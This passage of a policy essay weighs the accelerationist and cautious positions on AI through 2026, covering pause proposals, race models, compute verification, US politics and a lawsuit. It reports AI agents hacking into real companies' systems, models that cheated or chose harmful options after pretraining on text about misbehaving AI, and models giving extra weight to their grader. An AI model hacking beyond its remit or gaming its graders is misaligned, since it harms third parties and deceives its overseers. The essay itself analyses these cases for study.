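An accelerationist can reasonably answer that engineers told these agents to hack, switched off their safeguards and overlooked basic security. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. But its first search had missed one of the four incidents, and it used Claude to check the 9.2 million transcripts that looked most suspicious, so the result depends partly on how well one Claude model can judge others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents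 to poor security and to two faults in the models themselves: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better security would have prevented the incidents, but the models would still have had both faults.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's assessment, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that assessment for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

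Accelerationists can fairly quote the first half of that verdict against anyone who thinks present models are about to take over. But the reason behind it should worry them, because it stops applying as models improve. If developers are relying on their models being too weak to do harm, each more capable model will need some other protection, and the company that builds such a model first will have had the least time to develop one.

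### What a pause would be for

A common reply is that a pause solves nothing by itself. If researchers don't know how to align a superintelligence today, they may not know in six months either, and patients will have waited longer for cures.

Amodei argues that the 2023 letter came too early. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so he thinks studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show the faults that researchers need to understand, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He is probably right that researchers can learn more from a year with the models of 2026. But the 2023 letter also asked for shared rules and outside audits, and governments could have started on those before the models became dangerous.

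A pause can also create danger when it ends. If chip factories kept running and companies kept spending, the first training run after a halt could be much larger than the last one before. The biggest runs have been growing four- or fivefold a year, so a two-year pause might end in a jump of 16 to 25 times, with no intermediate models to learn from. An agreement could avoid this by also limiting chip production, or by raising the permitted size in steps. Amodei's slower pace avoids it too, but leaves companies less margin for error if the danger comes sooner than they expect.

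A delay helps only if researchers use it to work on safety. Cotra reports that after the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed some of their training for this purpose. This shows that companies in a race can sometimes slow down voluntarily, although in this case they did so after the accidents.

### Whether China would stop

Many accelerationists say that if America slows down, China will win. Amodei agrees that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, so if American companies alone paused for a year, they might lose their lead.

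People who favour racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither did. Whether they are right depends on how much danger a second racer adds. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 10% if China raced alone and 40% if America joined in, with each country then equally likely to win. On the scale of the racing model, where *e* is the share of a good future's value that a Chinese victory would destroy, staying out is worth 0.9(1 − *e*) to America and racing is worth 0.6(1 − *e*/2). Racing is better only if *e* is above 0.5. If America's entry raised the risk only to 20%, the threshold would be 0.2. If it added no risk, America should race however likely catastrophe was, because staying out wouldn't make it less likely.

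*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similarly bleak result with a more elaborate model, in which players race as if there were no risk, however large the shared catastrophe would be. Other work is more hopeful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes rivals more likely to race, so a country can't treat the other side's choice as fixed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

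Governments have misjudged their rivals before. The Manhattan Project began as a race against a German atomic bomb, but Germany had given up on a full-scale programme by 1942, and the Americans built their bomb anyway. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was far ahead.

The evidence on China is mixed. In 2017 its government set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the heads of Alibaba and DeepSeek have both said they are aiming for AGI or beyond. But the government's "AI Plus" plan of 2025 is mostly about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, which doesn't look like a crash programme for superintelligence. In January 2025 one of China's vice premiers told the World Economic Forum that nobody can accelerate with confidence without reliable brakes. Amodei notes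 that in September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It is hard to be sure from this evidence whether Beijing would sign a treaty, but if the United States raced openly, it would give Beijing a reason to refuse.

### Catching a defector

Even if both governments wanted an agreement, each would be tempted to cheat. Suppose they agree to wait until the risk has fallen to 5%. That is worth 0.95(1 − *e*/2) to each, compared with 0.6(1 − *e*/2) from an open race. But suppose one could race in secret while the other waited, with a 10% risk of catastrophe and a certain win otherwise. It would get 0.9, which is better than keeping the agreement if *e* is above about 0.1. So an agreement between countries that distrust each other needs a way to detect cheating.

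Large training runs are fairly easy to detect. They need tens of thousands of specialised chips, and nearly all the best chips depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips uses about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, and its cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The owner would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check that the recorded training could have produced the snapshots.

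Inspectors could detect a forbidden run without checking every chip. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for such a run. If inspectors examine 50 chips at random each month, they have about a 40% chance of catching the run in the first month and a 95% chance within six months. This works only for chips they know about, so they would also have to track chips from the factory onwards. Nobody has yet tried such a system between rival powers.

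McConaghy and Hsu both argue that a single defector would be enough to defeat a slowdown. That is true of a large defector, but one with a hundredth of a leading company's computing power would need 25 years for a training run that takes the company three months. However, training methods keep improving. If the computing power needed for the same result kept falling by two-thirds each year, then after four years the defector could achieve it in less than four months. Methods would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. But a fixed limit on computing power would still become less effective over time, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict the research as well.

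### Restraint in other technologies

People have held back useful technologies before. In 1974 a committee of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, all of them complied. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with rules on containment, and the research resumed. This conditional pause worked, but it involved a modest number of university laboratories, with little money at stake. Accelerationists can also point out that most of the feared dangers turned out to be small.

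Other agreements have survived a defector. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and no rush of imitators followed. Also in 2018, atmospheric scientists noticed that someone was again making CFC-11, a gas the Montreal Protocol had banned because it damages the ozone layer. They traced much of it to eastern China, the authorities there cracked down, and emissions fell sharply within about two years.

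The worst failure is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building the largest germ weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspections, and a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory.

AI falls somewhere between these cases. Its data centres are easier to find than a germ laboratory, but the commercial reward for cheating is far larger than it was for gene splicing in 1974. Secret use of software would also be harder to trace than a gas in the air. These cases show that restraint can work, but none of the technologies involved was expected to give its owner a lead over everyone else in nearly every field at once.

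### Whether predictions of doom fulfil themselves

Land's circle at Warwick used the word "hyperstition" for a fiction that makes itself real. Some accelerationists think the safety movement has produced one. Language models learn from text, and a lot of that text describes AI deceiving people and seizing power. A model trained on thousands of such stories may learn that this is how an AI behaves.

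There is some evidence that what training text says about AI affects how models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues trained language models from scratch, varying how much of the text was about AI behaving well or badly. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models noticeably more likely to choose the harmful option in test scenarios, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models helpful weakened both effects but didn't remove them. In 2025, Anthropic researchers had reported that documents that merely described Claude as cheating on its tasks made models cheat more, although ordinary later training removed the worst of the effect.

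These experiments give developers a good reason to choose their training text carefully. They are no reason to stop discussing the risk, since developers can filter out the gloomy documents or outweigh them with a larger number of encouraging ones, and either is much easier than persuading novelists and researchers to keep quiet. Accelerationist writing would need filtering too, since Verdon has told interviewers that unmodified humans will die out.

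Gloomy text in the training data also can't explain the trend that Højmark and colleagues measured. Their early and late snapshots came from the same training run and had been trained on the same books and web pages. They differed in the amount of reinforcement learning, and the late snapshots, which had more of it, gave more weight to the grader.

Predictions of doom may have sped up AI by influencing the people who read them. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, because he got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind get funding and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing him. But anyone who warns that a technology could give its owner control of the world also advertises it to people who want that control. Some founders of today's AI companies first took superintelligence seriously because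 of people who feared it.

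## Accelerationism and caution in American politics (2025 and 2026)

In the United States, accelerationists did well in 2025 and badly in 2026. In 2025, the federal government scrapped its main AI safety rules and tried to stop the states from enforcing theirs. In 2026, AI agents broke into other companies' computers, voters turned against data centres, and the same government got AI companies to promise to hire safety auditors.

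### The repeal, the Action Plan and the fight over state laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it, and Donald Trump repealed it on his first day back in office, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). In February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". He also warned that big companies may ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors, an argument accelerationists had been making for two years.

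In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which described AI as a race for global dominance. Agencies were to cut regulations, speed up permits for data centres and encourage companies to release open-weight models.

There is good evidence that one group of accelerationists influenced all this. Andreessen endorsed Trump in July 2024, partly because he disliked Biden's approach to AI, and said after the election that he was spending about half his time at Trump's Florida home helping the new team prepare. Two partners from his firm then took government jobs, Sriram Krishnan as a White House adviser on AI and Scott Kupor as head of the federal personnel office.

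Beyond that, most of the evidence is that these policies resemble what e/acc wants, and nobody has traced any of them to its thermodynamic arguments. Anyone who wanted to beat China or please the technology industry might have written much the same Action Plan. The places where these motives conflict are more informative. Verdon wants computing power spread as widely as possible, but the plan called for stricter enforcement of the limits on selling advanced chips abroad. It also recommended government tests of leading models for national security risks, and research into how to interpret and control AI. Some of the plan wasn't new, since Biden had signed an order in his last week in office opening federal land to AI data centres.

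Accelerationists also lost the biggest fight of 2025, which was over state regulation of AI. Congress had passed hardly any AI laws, so the states had become the main regulators. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that accelerationists had captured the government. An attempt to put a similar ban in the annual defence bill failed in December, and Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order couldn't cancel those laws, because a president can't override state law alone. In 2026 the White House proposed a national framework that would override them without creating a new regulator, but Congress had not enacted it by July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework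 for AI 2026* (2026).

### The June order and Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that moved slightly toward caution, telling the Treasury and two security agencies to work with companies to find and fix software flaws. CGTN reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, blindsided White House staff who had believed he supported the order. Sacks had just written that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America".

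The order also led to a voluntary framework for government reviews of the most advanced models. The administration kept the framework confidential, so outsiders couldn't tell what the companies had agreed to. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of AI policy advocates, asked Trump to publish it.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. By then both companies had admitted that their agents had broken into real computer systems. Coxon wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

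In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't accuse either of faking it. As an insider, he described researchers who could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had predicted the researchers' behaviour with a model in 2013.

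Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

Some accelerationists have long dismissed such warnings as advertising, and Musk called the episode a psy-op. But *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) reports that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares two months before he would have owned them, so he probably meant what he said. He could still be wrong, and Hubinger's 10% is a personal guess. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is better evidence, because he runs the work and would know if there were a plan.

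More than two dozen members of Congress called for action. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate backed the same safety bill.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports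 that the companies also said they would work to keep their AI from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord resembles the first step he had proposed that month, but the signatories didn't agree to limit the pace of development.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the signatories agreed to on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

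Oddly, the auditors start work a month before the companies must have any standards to audit against. The auditors have no deadline, and no one has to publish their findings. Companies pay their own financial auditors too, but those auditors follow rules that the companies didn't write, and investors can sue them. AI safety auditors have no such rules and, as Cotra pointed out, no settled methods of measurement.

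The accord could still matter. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits the companies to monitoring "the alignment of models around critical areas". Less than two years earlier, the vice president had dismissed safety worries as hand-wringing. The accelerationists kept their preferred method, self-regulation by companies, but the summer's incidents had forced safety back onto the agenda.

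### Who paid for the midterm campaigns

Both sides also spent heavily on the congressional elections of 3 November, mainly through super PACs. These committees can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with the candidates.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

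Public First launched a few months later to oppose it and support stronger safeguards. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money, and Anthropic gave $40 million to a connected non-profit. Anthropic has attached a condition that its money can't go towards elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaigned against candidates they considered too friendly to the industry. Their money came from technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

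The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Leading the Future then faltered. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it received no new donations between July and September, and that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Much of its late spending went to candidates who were going to win anyway, including Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

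### Why the published totals differ

News reports gave very different totals for this spending, mostly because they counted different things. The largest total is in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge | $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
| Gage | $72.3 million | AI super PACs up to 6 November, including the two newer groups |
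| Stan | $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats |
| White | $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency groups together |

Gage divides the $72.3 million into $27.9 million from the accelerationist side and $44.4 million from everyone who wanted more regulation. The accelerationists started with a reputation for limitless money, but they spent less than two-thirds as much as their opponents.

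Spending totals can differ even for a single race. Published figures for what AI groups spent on Darline Graham, a Republican who ran for the Senate in South Carolina, range from $3.2 million in official filings to $4.8 million in press reports. White gives nearly $4.1 million.

The totals also leave out a lot of spending. The three largest gifts to Leading the Future add up to $75 million. It had spent about $28 million on candidates and had just over $20 million left, so it had spent roughly $27 million on other things, presumably staff, general advertising and state politics.

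### What the midterm results can show

Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage attributes to it, including Graham's. Public First's Democrats won, and most of its Republicans lost. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together claimed that all 11 of their combined targets were defeated. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so the 11 targets were ten people.

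Party explains the election results better than AI does, so the results are weak evidence that voters punished accelerationists. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage names 13 general-election candidates whom the two big networks supported in races of any interest. All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In one Florida district the networks backed opposite sides, and the Democrat, whom Leading the Future supported, won.

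A few results don't fit the wave. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, won a San Francisco seat against another Democrat with Public First's help. Guardrails Alliance opposed Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat, and he lost. Two races are too few to show that the money decided the outcomes, and Wiener was already well known in San Francisco.

Isolating the effect of the money would be difficult even with more races. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, notes that the country voted a bit more than four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. Even if AI advertising moved a race by one point, which would be a large effect, it would be hard to distinguish from an error of that size. The groups also choose where to spend, so a committee that backs safe candidates or attacks vulnerable Republicans in a Democratic year will have a good record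 whether or not its advertisements persuade anyone.

The AI spending was also small compared with other political spending. White counts $74.7 million that AI and cryptocurrency groups spent on the losing side of competitive races, but more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent in Ohio. The Fulcrum's *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans* (2026) estimates that Musk alone spent more than six times as much as all the AI super PACs combined, and his side also lost. In October, Altman had said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

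### Data centres and public opinion

On the same day, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

These votes are bad news for anyone who wants AI to grow as fast as possible, because companies need somewhere to put the chips. They are weaker evidence that voters fear superintelligence. People who live near a proposed data centre worry about electricity bills and the local power supply, and might object just as much to an aluminium smelter. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so 40 out of 41 isn't representative of the country. A town that refuses a data centre may only move it to the next county, which wouldn't make AI safer.

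National polls give a better idea of what people think about the speed of AI development. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 55% of Americans said slowing it would be good, and 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, though the question didn't separate the two.

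An accelerationist can answer that most people know little about AI and that majorities have been wrong about new technology before. That is a fair reply about how dangerous AI is, but it doesn't answer Häggström's objection about consent, because even a slim majority for slowing down means that the public has not consented to going faster.

### Critics who reject both camps

Some critics think accelerationists and advocates of caution share the same roots. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, lists the movements in the acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, modern cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope to spread intelligence through the universe, and longtermists give great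 weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and a dream of superior successors to humanity, which they trace to eugenics. In their view, this dream leads people in both camps to treat AGI as destiny, even though engineers could build limited tools for particular jobs instead.

Torres used to believe much of this. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026), they describe how Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* persuaded them that nobody could stop the technology, so they embraced it and later worked as a research assistant on the sequel. They now reject that conclusion. Torres also cites a New York Times profile in which Amodei talks enthusiastically to a friend about the same book in 2007.

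The account of shared origins is largely right. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both posted to the Extropians email list, and Verdon named his company Extropic. Bostrom and Verdon both attach great value to future digital minds. But people with the same influences can reach opposite conclusions, and one side may still be right. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which puts him much closer to Torres than to Verdon on that question.

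Safety advocates reply that their case doesn't depend on any of these ideologies. People with no interest in space colonies or digital minds can still object to a machine that might kill their children. Religious leaders and Steve Bannon, who are not transhumanists, signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh objected in 2023 that the TESCREAL idea works like a conspiracy theory and ignores transhumanists on the political left.

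Accelerationists object to being grouped with effective altruists because they founded e/acc to oppose effective altruism. Andreessen writes in his manifesto that techno-optimists are not utopians, and he calls their outlook "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". He has since put $25 million into an election, which makes the second claim harder to believe.

Maréchal goes further than Gebru and Torres. She calls the belief in imminent superintelligence a cult whose members now hold power, and urges people in AI policy to stop treating its claims as settled fact. But she describes the predicted machines as "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent", and few people in this dispute predict anything like that. A system could take over computer networks without feeling anything or knowing everything. It is also harder to call the idea hype now that AI agents have hacked into real companies.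 Her stronger point is that a few very rich people are making choices for everyone based on beliefs that most voters have never examined.

In *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, Toscano (2026) asks whether the technology industry and the "spectre" of superintelligence are producing a new form of power that should be called technofascism. His main example is Palantir, which sells data analysis to armies and immigration police. He warns against paying too much attention to what technology billionaires say, because liberal and conservative governments alike built many of the tools that the far right now uses. He also notes that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, began presenting himself as a man of the centre-left soon after the Democrats won. Karp's shift is a reason to doubt explanations of policy based on ideology, since a company can change its philosophy quickly and keep its contracts.

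The word technofascism covers too much, though. Toscano's examples range from Musk's support for far-right parties to Amodei's hopes for lasting American dominance. Both may be objectionable, but a voter choosing between the two men's AI policies would need to know how they differ.

Toscano also doubts that Coxon was a whistleblower, because people in the industry talk about extinction all the time. He notes that 92 of the 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus for investors cover risk factors, and that the prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list every danger they can think of in such documents, partly so that shareholders can't sue them later. The prospectus is therefore weak evidence that the risk is real, but it does confirm that Coxon had revealed no secret. His resignation was news because he acted on what his colleagues also said they believed.

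Duncan says that people from the same small community in Berkeley build AI at the companies, test it at the safety institutes and decide which safety research gets money. Friends may therefore hesitate to fail one another's work. The accord's outside auditors could help if the companies choose them from beyond that community.

### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

Nine days after the election, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The four non-profits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, which Congress had not done (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Two of the non-profits are consumer and child-safety groups with no roots in the Extropian movement.

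The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A court can order a company to stop such a practice, and the plaintiffs don't have to wait for a catastrophe. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs name five practices, including letting AI systems improve themselves and developing AGI or superintelligence at all.

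The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. No law forbids building AGI, so they have to show that doing so breaks some other law or counts as unfair. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this statute have also had to show that they lost money or property themselves. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation may count resources it diverted to fight the practice as such a loss, which may be enough here. Judges are usually reluctant to shut down an industry when legislators have considered doing so and decided against it. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline, and those harms should be easier to argue in court than extinction.

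Much of the complaint consists of warnings from the companies' own executives. This is clever because the companies can hardly call the danger absurd when their leaders have described it, but it also gives other executives a reason to keep quiet. If a court treats Hubinger's honesty as evidence against Anthropic, the next person in his position may not tell the public that there is no plan.

As of 13 November, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled. Even a complete victory would bind only five companies. Microsoft, Amazon and every developer in China could carry on, so the plaintiffs would still need the national law and the international agreement that safety advocates have so far failed to get.
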